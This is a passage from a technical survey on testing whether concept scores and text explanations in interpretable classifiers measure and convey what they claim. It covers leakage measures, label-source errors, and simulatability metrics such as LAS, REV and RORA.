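The measure is 0 if the classifier can only guess ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) and 1.6 if it is wrong 10% of the time. The maximum is 2. If the value is large, what the detector learned may not carry over.

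On Elements, an artificial dataset of coloured and textured shapes with known concepts, the measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy between datasets. On real photographs, the correlation was above 0.85, but this was a limited test because it used only two datasets, the birds and Broden. The measure is one of the more practical tests because it needs no concept labels for the task's own images. However, it would miss a detector that was already wrong on its training images. If the task's images matched those, the measure would be near zero even if the "bill" detector responded to the bird's body.

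The systematic-error measure applies when a model such as CLIP supplies the labels. Let $\tilde c_k(x)$ be the supplied label for concept $k$ in image $x$, $c_k^*(x)$ the true one, and $a_j(x)$ the image network's activation $j$. For a linear detector, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that learning from the supplied labels leads to the same result as learning from the true ones if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c_k(x)-c_k^*(x))\,a_j(x)\big]=0$$

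for every concept and every activation. In other words, the labelling errors may be frequent as long as they have nothing to do with what the network detects.

Suppose an activation for water is 1 in two photographs and 0 in two others. If CLIP wrongly labels both water scenes "boat", the errors are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the average product of activation and error is 0.5. The detector will learn to predict boats wherever there is water. If CLIP instead wrongly adds a boat to one water scene and misses a real boat in the other, the errors are 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the average product is zero because they cancel out.

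The researchers measured both the size of the errors and their correlation with the activations. They also needed an independent check of the concepts, so they replaced each model's trained label predictor with a fixed one that used the correct rule for turning true concepts into labels. The results on Elements were:

| How the concept detectors learned | Concept accuracy on the task | Label accuracy, trained predictor | Label accuracy, fixed predictor |
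|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained label predictor hid all of these faults. Detectors trained on randomly corrupted labels still worked, as the theory predicts, but those trained on a vision-language model's labels did not. Grounding DINO, an object detector that VLG-CBM uses to label its concepts, gave the worst result. Label accuracy was perfect with the trained predictor but barely above guessing (about 3%) with the fixed one. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest that Grounding DINO, which learned from natural photographs,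 can't recognise concepts in plain shapes on a white background. The failure may therefore be much milder on ordinary photographs, although the labels from all three models also had systematic errors on the birds.

The fixed predictor is the most informative test in this group because it combines all the scores in the way their names imply. It requires a known rule from concepts to labels. Elements has such a rule, but few real tasks do. Measuring the systematic errors requires true concept labels, and a designer who has those could train on them instead. This measurement is probably most useful for comparing sources of labels on a small annotated sample.

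### Correcting scores and swapping detectors

Correcting concept scores at test time, as Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, also tests whether the scores measure the concepts they are named after. If the "yellow belly" score measures whether a belly is yellow, replacing a wrong score with the true value should improve the label prediction, or at least not make it worse. For soft scores, Kalampalikis and colleagues follow Koh and colleagues in using the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores instead of exact zeros and ones, which keeps the corrected values within the range the label predictor was trained on.

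On the clothing pictures with eight concepts, each correction made the ordinary CBM less accurate, until its accuracy fell to the 60% that the true concepts allow. This is consistent with its large surplus accuracy. On the birds, some corrections also lowered the CBM's accuracy, even though surplus accuracy could not detect any leakage there.

To turn this into a number, Parisini and colleagues replace every score with the true concept value. They compare the resulting accuracy with that of a reference predictor of the same type trained on the true concepts from the start:

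$$S_{\text{int}}=\text{accuracy of the reference predictor}-\text{accuracy after all corrections}.$$

On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, two jointly trained CBMs, one with $\lambda=0.1$ and one with $\lambda=0.01$, both had perfect concept and label accuracy, so neither measure distinguished them. After correction, the model with $\lambda=0.1$ matched the reference predictor, while the model with $\lambda=0.01$ fell 67 points short of it.

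In the crest model, correcting the scores removes the flag from birds with only a red breast. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, and $S_{\text{int}}$ is 25 points. In the warbler model, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, but the reference predictor also gets 50%, so $S_{\text{int}}$ is zero. When important concepts are missing, reporting accuracy before and after correction is therefore more useful than reporting $S_{\text{int}}$ alone.

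Parisini and colleagues treat a poor response to corrections as certain evidence of leakage and a good response as weak evidence against it. They seem right about good responses, since concept embedding models can respond well for the wrong reason. But "certain" is a little strong for poor responses, because a label predictor might also respond badly to corrected values that were rare in training.

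Researchers who have no concept labels can test concept scores by swapping parts between models. They train two CBMs separately on the same list of concepts, then connect the concept detectors of one to the label predictor of the other. If the "yellow belly" score in both models measures whether a bird has a yellow belly, the combined model should still classify birds correctly. Suppose one model gives goldfinches a "yellow belly" score of 0.97 and warblers 0.83, and the other learns the reverse. Each is 100% accurate alone. After the swap, the label predictor calls every goldfinch a warbler and every warbler a goldfinch, so accuracy is zero.

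A private code will probably fail such a swap unless both models learned the same one. But the swap can miss a fault that both models learned from the same data. If CLIP labelled the concepts for both, both will reproduce its errors. Similarly, two bird models that infer the bill from the body will work well with each other's detectors. The fixed predictor in the Elements experiments is a stricter version of the swap because it did not learn from any model's scores or from CLIP's labels.

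### Do the measures agree?

On the three invented models, the tests give very different answers:

| Test | Warbler model | Crest model | Swapped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Surplus accuracy | 50 points | 0 | 0 |
| CTL, averaged over concepts | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 |
| ICL | needs two concepts | 0.41 | 0 |
| Makonnen and colleagues' measure | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| $S_{\text{int}}$ | 0 | 25 points | 0 |

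No single test finds all three faults, but concept accuracy and CTL together do, which is a reason to report both. They would still miss a model that detects the bill from the body if the two always occur together in the test images. Editing the images, as Heidemann and colleagues did, is a better test for this problem.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of leakage. The crest score contains information about red breasts, another concept on the list. Makonnen and colleagues count only information that the full list of true concepts leaves out, so they find no leakage here. Parisini and colleagues do find leakage, because they compare each score with the concept it is named after. Their definition suits a user who reads or corrects scores one at a time, since correcting the crest score breaks the model.

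Results on trained models are also mixed. Parisini and colleagues compared their two scores, CTL and ICL, and the older oracle impurity score with $S_{\text{int}}$ on eight datasets. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL and from −0.06 to 0.82 for the oracle impurity score. They report that both of their scores outperform the older one on every dataset, but only CTL does; ICL had a slightly lower correlation than the older score on three datasets. The comparison also treats $S_{\text{int}}$ as the standard, although the researchers say that a good response to corrections can hide leakage, so a moderate correlation may partly reflect faults in $S_{\text{int}}$.

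Schmalwasser and colleagues measured leakage in four of their Elements models using Makonnen and colleagues' measure. The models' average concept error ranged from 0 to 0.5, but their leakage scores stayed between 0.0040 and 0.0048. This is expected because shape, colour and texture fully determine the label in Elements. A model could therefore get an excellent leakage score even if its concepts were badly wrong.

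The paper's own measures also conflict. Labelling errors had the lowest average correlation with the activations for Grounding DINO (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), so the paper names Grounding DINO as the preferred source of labels by this criterion. The order reversed with the fixed label predictor, where Grounding DINO scored 4%, CLIP 54% and DINOv3 78%. The differences in correlation are tiny, and under the theory the size of the errors matters too, so correlation alone is a poor guide to choosing a source of labels.

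Even concept accuracy and the fixed predictor's accuracy rank some detectors differently in the Elements results. Detectors that learned from several objects sharing a concept were only 70% accurate on concepts, yet the fixed predictor reached 99% accuracy with their scores. Detectors that learned from Grounding DINO were 85% accurate on concepts, but the fixed predictor reached only 4% with their scores. The first set probably ranked the concepts correctly but put the cut-off in the wrong place. The second set probably marked concepts as absent too often, which is correct for most concepts in most images but doesn't help identify any of them.

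*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* found that when CBMs learn from vision-language models, the labels could differ considerably from experts' labels, depending on the task, and that concept accuracy was not strongly correlated with other measures of concept quality. A designer who replaces annotators with CLIP therefore can't rely on one good score, and still needs some expert labels to find out which scores to trust.

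### What people do with concept scores

None of these tests shows whether the scores help anyone. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 705 people to classify ten items each. In one study, 363 participants used a CBM with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request" to judge whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 participants decided which of two sparrow species each photograph showed, from features such as "striped chest" and "white throat".

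Both CBMs used six concepts and independent training. For each participant, the researchers chose eight items that the model classified correctly and two that it misclassified. Participants worked without help, with the predicted label, with the label and concepts, or with concepts they could also change to see a new prediction.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
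| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, participants were more accurate with concepts than with no help, but the advantage of concepts over the label alone was small and not statistically significant. On emails the model got wrong, participants with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those with only the label. This suggests the concepts helped some people notice the model's mistakes, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

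On the sparrow task, participants who could change concepts were 86% accurate, against 79% for those with only the label, once the researchers excluded people who never changed any. The participants who remained may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues think this can't explain the whole difference, because the same exclusion had no effect on the email task. But being careful may have helped more with the sparrows, where the features were plainly visible and most participants didn't know the birds, than with the emails, where people often had to decide for themselves what counted as "time pressure".

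The study also shows how well ordinary users check concepts. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. On the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones. About a third of participants changed nothing. If they saw the same share of wrong concepts as the others, the others corrected about half of the wrong sparrow concepts and a third of the wrong email concepts. The researchers chose sparrow photographs in which every feature was clearly visible and checked the labels by hand, so users of an ordinary bird model would probably miss more wrong concepts.

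Participants who changed concepts were also less inclined than those given only the label to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Overall trust didn't differ significantly between the two groups, and the researchers suggest that seeing wrong concepts may have lowered the rating against a novice. They didn't systematically vary the concepts' accuracy, so the study can't show how much of the benefit depended on it. Giving some participants the same predictions with the concept names swapped would test this directly.

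## Which tests show whether a text explanation informs and is used?

Text has no direct counterpart to concept accuracy, because a concept score can be compared with a true value while many different sentences can explain the same case. Researchers instead test what a reader can learn from the text and whether the prediction depends on its meaning. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, an XBM might describe a flycatcher well but classify it from the image, so the text informs the reader without affecting the prediction. If a strict text-explanation model writes only the species name, the prediction depends entirely on the text, but the reader learns nothing beyond the label.

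### Can a reader predict the model's answer?

In a simulation test, a person or a separate model (the simulator) tries to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The raw gain is the simulator's accuracy with the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone. The subtraction removes credit for outputs the simulator could guess from the input, but an explanation can still produce a large gain by stating the answer. For example, "The answer is contradiction" lets the simulator predict the output perfectly without explaining why the model chose it.

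Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction, the leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS). They call an explanation leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the text alone. They compute the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking cases, then take the plain average of the two:

$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac12\,(G_{\text{leaking}}+G_{\text{non-leaking}}),\qquad G_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\Big).$$

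Here $x_i$ is the input, $e_i$ the explanation, $\hat y_i$ the model's output and $n_k$ the number of cases in group $k$. Each bracket is 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the output from the terms after the bar, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the text alone reveals the output in 80 of 100 cases. The explanation raises the simulator's accuracy by 20 points on those 80 and lowers it by 5 on the other 20. The raw gain is $0.8\times20-0.2\times5=15$ points, but LAS weights the two groups equally and is $(20-5)/2=7.5$, so a model can't raise its score just by giving the answer away more often.

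"Leaking" has a milder meaning here than "leakage" does for concept scores. "Holding a stick means using one's hands" leaks because anyone who has seen a few such explanations can tell that it supports a contradiction. Hase and colleagues don't consider this kind of leaking a fault. They estimate that about 85% of human explanations leak on a set of common-sense questions and 97% on e-SNLI.

They compared human explanations with those of four designs built on T5, a general language model. The results for the common-sense questions were:

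| Source of the explanations | Simulator accuracy with the explanation | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| One model, explanation written for its own answer | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| One model, explanation written without the answer | 81.1% | −7.1 |
| Explanation first, then a separate classifier | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| An explanation for every possible answer, then a separate classifier | 88.5% | 10.3 |

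The explanations that made the simulator most accurate did not measurably help it after the adjustment (−1.3, with a margin of error of about 4 points). They would have ranked above the human explanations on simulator accuracy alone.

However, LAS is poorly suited to strict text-explanation models, in which the label predictor always recovers the output from the text alone. If a simulator does this equally well, every case falls in the leaking group, and the score is undefined because there are no non-leaking cases to average. Even at a leak rate of 97%, the remaining 3% of cases determine half the score.

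The simulator also trains on the model's own explanations and outputs, so it could learn that "dax" means cardinal. LAS would then classify "dax" as leaking, along with "red with a crest".

To check the trained simulator, three of the researchers did its job by hand for 600 cases. They agreed with it about whether the text leaked the answer in 78% of cases, and about the effect of the explanation in 59%. People were better at predicting people's answers and models were better at predicting models' answers, with an average difference of 12.8 points. A trained simulator's success therefore doesn't guarantee that a person would do as well. Asking people to rate the explanations doesn't solve the problem either, because crowd workers' ratings had little relation to LAS and were best predicted by whether the text alone gave away the answer.

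### How much does the text add to a restated answer?

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with a sentence that only restates the question and answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", that sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one evaluator, $g'$, to predict the label from the restatement $b$, and another, $g$, to predict it from the restatement and the explanation $r$ together. The score for a case with label $y$ is

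$$\text{REV}=\log g(y\mid r,b)-\log g'(y\mid b).$$

If the label's probability is 0.5 with the restatement alone and 0.9 once the explanation is added, REV is $\ln(0.9/0.5)\approx0.59$. An explanation that only repeats the restatement should score about zero, and one that points to another answer scores below zero.

On one set of common-sense questions, human explanations averaged 0.79. Model explanations averaged 0.78 when the model was given the correct answer and asked to justify it, 0.58 when it answered before explaining, and 0.56 when it explained before answering. Crowd workers who judged 230 of the questions ranked the four sources in the same order, but LAS scores reversed the last two. Human explanations from e-SNLI scored only 0.08, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the stock phrases that Camburu and colleagues had tried to filter out.

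They also applied REV to the written reasoning of two large language models. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its reasoning scored 0.92. LaMDA, a Google model, answered 59% correctly, but its reasoning scored 0.99. For both models, the scores were similar whether the answer was right or wrong. The text usually supported the answer the model gave, and accuracy did not indicate how much the text added.

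REV's evaluators are trained on explanations that people wrote, so they can't learn a model's private code, which is an advantage over LAS. But they don't measure whether an explanation is true. Chen and colleagues scored knowledge-base sentences that contained the right answer but didn't explain it. These averaged 0.26, against 1.14 for human explanations of the same questions, but the difference wasn't clear in every case. For a question about where to put a car near a house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 and the human explanation 0.48. In another test, they added noise to a model's input, and the model explained backache as "the state of being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line". That explanation scored 1.33, almost as much as the 1.36 for the model's explanation without noise.

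A more basic problem is that the restatement already contains the answer, so even a good explanation adds nothing for an evaluator that reads the restatement well. This can ruin the measure for yes-or-no questions. It did little harm with multiple-choice questions, because the options vary from one question to the next and the evaluator doesn't see them.

### Making the evaluator ignore the giveaway

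*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the failure on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer. One is about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and its human explanation consists of three facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The researchers compared four kinds of explanation: the facts alone, the sentence "The answer is True" alone, the facts followed by that sentence, and a restatement of the question and answer. A good measure should give the facts a high score with or without the added sentence, and give low scores to the sentence alone and the restatement.

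RORA tries to achieve this in three steps:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. It is too weak to reason, so the words it relies on are probably giveaways.
2. A language model rewrites those words once for each possible label, so that the same facts appear with "True" and with "False".
3. An evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it towards a rule that works equally well on each. A word that changes from version to version while the correct label stays the same is of no use to such a rule.

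If $p_\Phi$ is the resulting evaluator and $p_\Theta$ a model that sees only the question, the score is the average over test cases of

$$\log p_\Phi(y\mid x,r)-\log p_\Theta(y\mid x).$$

The measures use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column. Rationale quality (RQ) is the raw gain with the correct label as the target instead of the model's output.

| Text | RORA | REV | LAS | RQ |
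|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 |

Only RORA produces the right order. REV scored the bare answer highest, and RQ couldn't distinguish the bare answer from the facts with the answer attached. When Jiang and colleagues left out the three steps and trained the evaluator directly, it also scored the bare answer highest, so the right order evidently depends on those steps.

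RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as crowd workers did. Its correlation with their judgements of individual explanations was only 0.36, though this was higher than REV's 0.05. The researchers acknowledge that RORA doesn't test whether an explanation is true or consistent. It also needs tuning, because too strong a penalty makes the evaluator unlearn useful facts as well, and all scores fall towards zero.

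RORA's main weakness for image classification is probably its first step, in which a small model learns which words predict the label. In a true-or-false task, a fact about horses rarely predicts the label by itself, so a word that does is suspicious. In a bird description, however, "crest" and "red" are real evidence for a cardinal. The small model would learn this, and RORA might discard the best parts of a good description along with the species name. Removing only class names and their synonyms, as Cagliyan and colleagues do with captions, would avoid this but leave any private code in place.

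### Predicting what the model will do next

Another way to handle explanations that give away the answer is to ask the reader to predict the model's answer in a different case. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model explains its answer by saying the bird has a yellow belly. A reader can then predict that the answer may change for a similar bird with a white belly. The explanation "It is a flycatcher" gives away the original answer but doesn't help the reader predict the new one.

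*The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) describes two measures for tests in which a reader uses an explanation to predict a model's outputs on new cases. Precision is how often the predictions match the outputs, and generality is how varied the new cases are. It also reports that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often misled people about how the model would behave.

More recent studies usually replace the human reader with a language model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used GPT-5-mini as the judge, on reading-comprehension passages that each had several questions. Step-by-step reasoning helped it predict the explained model's other answers more than lists of important words did, even when those lists were written out as sentences. A second judge, DeepSeek-R1, gave the same overall result. The paper acknowledges that it is still unclear how closely such judges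 match human readers.

Another difficulty is that judges can sometimes predict a model's output from their own knowledge. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave language models a text classifier's predictions and explanations for some examples, then asked them to predict its output on new texts. The classifier had got half of the new texts wrong, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 when given only a task description and the class names. To do that, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Language models apparently tend to misclassify the same texts as the classifier, so they can predict many of its errors without any explanation.

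Explanations could then add little. Three of the four simulators gained slightly from them, while the weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse pattern. In one comparison, the classifier had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons by their biographies. Two methods both scored 0.712, although one's main concept for "dentist" was a list of academic words that counted against the class and the other's was a list including "D.D.S." and "teeth". Explanations helped most on datasets with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators could rely less on their own judgement.

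Replacing the class names with "Class_0" and "Class_1" means that the simulator has to learn from the examples and explanations what they stand for, but an explanation can then give away the prediction again by naming the class. Poché and colleagues added a baseline that does this, explaining each prediction of Class_0 with a word such as "surgeon", and it beat every real explanation method they tested. Hiding class names in the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a synonym would also reveal the class. Poché and colleagues recommend reporting this baseline, using several simulators, and choosing more cases that the classifier gets wrong.

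### Edits with a predicted result

These simulation tests don't involve the label predictor, so a text can pass them all without influencing the prediction. To find out whether the model uses its text, a tester has to change the text and observe how the label predictor responds. This is most informative if the tester works out beforehand what a model that reads the words in their ordinary sense would predict.

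Three hypothetical models all correctly classify a photograph of a cardinal. The *plain model* writes "red with a crest" and classifies from the text. The *relabelled model* also classifies from the text, but uses the swapped descriptions from the relabelling argument: "black all over" for cardinals, "yellow with black wings" for crows and "red with a crest" for goldfinches. The *image model* writes "red with a crest" but does not use the text, and instead classifies from the photograph, which it receives through a side channel. The table gives the answers that follow from how the three models work.

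| Change to the cardinal's text | Plain model | Relabelled model | Image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or translation | cardinal | probably cardinal | cardinal |
| The same model's text for a crow | crow | crow | cardinal |
| A person's description of a crow, "black all over" | crow | cardinal | cardinal |
| A contradiction, "yellow with black wings" | goldfinch | crow | cardinal |
| Random tokens | unpredictable | unpredictable | cardinal |

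Paraphrasing an explanation exposes a code that depends on exact words or punctuation, such as a comma for every negative review. It probably doesn't expose the relabelled model, because a label predictor built on a pretrained language model will treat "entirely black" much like "black all over". A model may also fail the test without using a code, if its label predictor was trained on only one captioner's sentences and handles an unfamiliar style poorly.

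Replacing the model's explanation with one it wrote for another case exposes the image model, because its answer doesn't change. This test can't expose the relabelled model, because the replacement uses the same code. To expose that model, the replacement has to come from someone who doesn't know the code. When a person writes "black all over", the relabelled model answers "cardinal", but anyone who understands the words would expect "crow".

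The contradiction makes both text-reading models change their answers, but only the plain model changes to the right one. A test that only counts changed answers would pass both. Random tokens, which Yamaguchi and Nishida tried on the XBM, are a weak control for a similar reason, because a meaningless string has no correct bird to check the answer against.

Real models are likely to fall between these three. If a tester swaps the text in 100 cases and the answer matches the new text in 60, the photograph in 30 and neither in 10, the model uses both sources. These counts are more useful than a drop in accuracy.

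### Readers who never trained with the explainer

A tester can also give the unedited text to a reader who learned English independently of the model. This reader will conclude that the plain model's text describes a cardinal and the relabelled model's text describes a crow. If the reader's answers agree with the model's about as often as the label predictor's do, the model is unlikely to be using a private code.

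The reader should not see the photograph, because a good birdwatcher, or a language model that recognises birds, could then ignore the text, as the simulators of Poché and colleagues could largely ignore the explanations. The reader's answers should also be compared with the model's answers rather than the true species. If a model mistakes a cardinal for a crow and its text says "black all over", a reader who answers "crow" has understood the text correctly.

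A poor result is harder to interpret because the reader may not know, for example, that cardinals have crests. A list of species with their usual features would help. A language model is a cheaper reader than a person, but the 12.8-point difference that Hase and colleagues found is a reason to check some of its answers against a person's. Their simulators had been trained on the models' explanations, so the difference may be smaller for a language model that hasn't been.

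Even when the text omits species names, an independent reader can't tell whether it describes this flycatcher or flycatchers in general. Finding out requires changing the photograph.

### Does the explanation keep up when the input changes?

Suppose someone edits the flycatcher's photograph so that its yellow belly becomes white. A model that describes the image should now write "white belly". If it still writes "yellow belly", it is describing the species it recognised rather than the bird in the picture. If the text stays the same but the label changes, the label must have come through a side channel that bypasses the text. If the text changes but the label stays the same, the result is harder to judge, because the rest of the description may be enough to identify the bird.

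*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tested a simpler version on two language models that explain their answers afterwards. A model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative and has to name the most important word. If it names "hate", the researchers black out that word and ask for the sentiment again in a new conversation. They count the explanation as faithful if the answer changes.

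They also trained the models in two ways, on correct labels and on explanations that named the word whose removal had most reduced the probability of the model's own answer. The table gives the share of explanations that passed.

| Model and task | Before training | Trained on correct labels | Trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment | 12.0% | 12.6% | 30.0% |
| 7B, sentence pairs | 19.9% | 16.1% | 45.7% |
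| 7B, news topics | 24.8% | 12.7% | 19.9% |
| 13B, sentiment | 14.0% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
| 13B, sentence pairs | 17.7% | 18.2% | 29.9% |
| 13B, news topics | 18.5% | 9.9% | 28.1% |

Training on correct labels left the explanations about as faithful as before or made them less so. Training on explanations made them more faithful in five of the six comparisons. Doi and colleagues report that neither kind of training significantly changed accuracy. Two versions of a model could therefore be about equally accurate while one named the decisive word more than twice as often. The improvement also carried over to some tasks and explanation styles that the models hadn't trained on.

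The low percentages make the explanations look worse than they were, because the test is strict. In "I hate this awful weather", blacking out "hate" leaves "awful", so the answer stays negative even if "hate" was the most important word. On 1,000 sentiment examples, blacking out the word with the largest measured effect changed the smaller model's answer only 34% of the time. With two possible labels, that is close to the maximum for any single word. The untrained model scored 12%, about a third of that, and came near the maximum after training.

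Testers can also edit the input until the prediction changes and then check whether the explanation reflects the edit. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing counterfactual test to classifiers that take both images and text. It also introduces an explainer for such classifiers and reports that this explainer beats other methods on the test. During training, a second classifier has to reproduce the original classifier's decision from the explainer's scores for every word in the vocabulary, added up over the sentence, rather than from the words a user sees. Those scores can carry information that the sentence lacks, much like the hidden states in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, so the second classifier's success is weak evidence about what the words convey.

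When a description plays no part in producing the label, there is no text input to edit. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, alter the image classifier's internal representation instead. They learn a map from the classifier's representation $z$ to CLIP's vector space, and use it to find the direction $\hat v_t$ that moves the image towards a text $t$. The influence of the text on class $c$ is

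$$g_c(z+\epsilon\hat v_t)-g_c(z),$$

where $g_c$ is the classifier's score for the class and $\epsilon$ is a small step. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, earlier methods produced "feeding on ground" and "birdseed", which fit the picture but would fit many other birds. The new method chose "orange mottled plumage".

With one standard image network, random texts lowered the predicted class's score 86% of the time. The top description from a method based on CLIP similarity lowered it 39% of the time, so a description can match an image well without describing anything that supported the prediction. Yamauchi and colleagues' descriptions lowered it only 4% of the time, as expected, because their method selects descriptions by their influence on this score. The class name would presumably also do well on this test.

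### Which tests detect which failures

The table compares the tests on four failures. "Gibberish" and "unrelated prose" both refer to text that secretly encodes the label, like "dax" or the relabelled birds. Accuracy can be high with text that encodes nothing only if there is a side channel, so that case belongs in the last column. A dagger marks entries based on reasoning rather than measurement.

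| Test | Gibberish | Label restatement | Unrelated prose | Side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | no† | no | no† | no† |
| REV | yes† | on some tasks | partly | no† |
| RORA | yes† | yes | yes† | no† |
| Simulation on new cases | yes† | not with hidden class names | weakly | partly† |
| Paraphrase or translation | yes† | no† | no† | no† |
| Contradiction written by a person | yes† | no† | yes† | yes† |
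| The model's own text for another case | no† | no† | no† | yes |
| Independent reader who sees only the text | yes† | no† | yes† | partly† |
| Change to the input | yes† | yes† | yes† | partly† |
| Random tokens | no† | no† | no† | partly |
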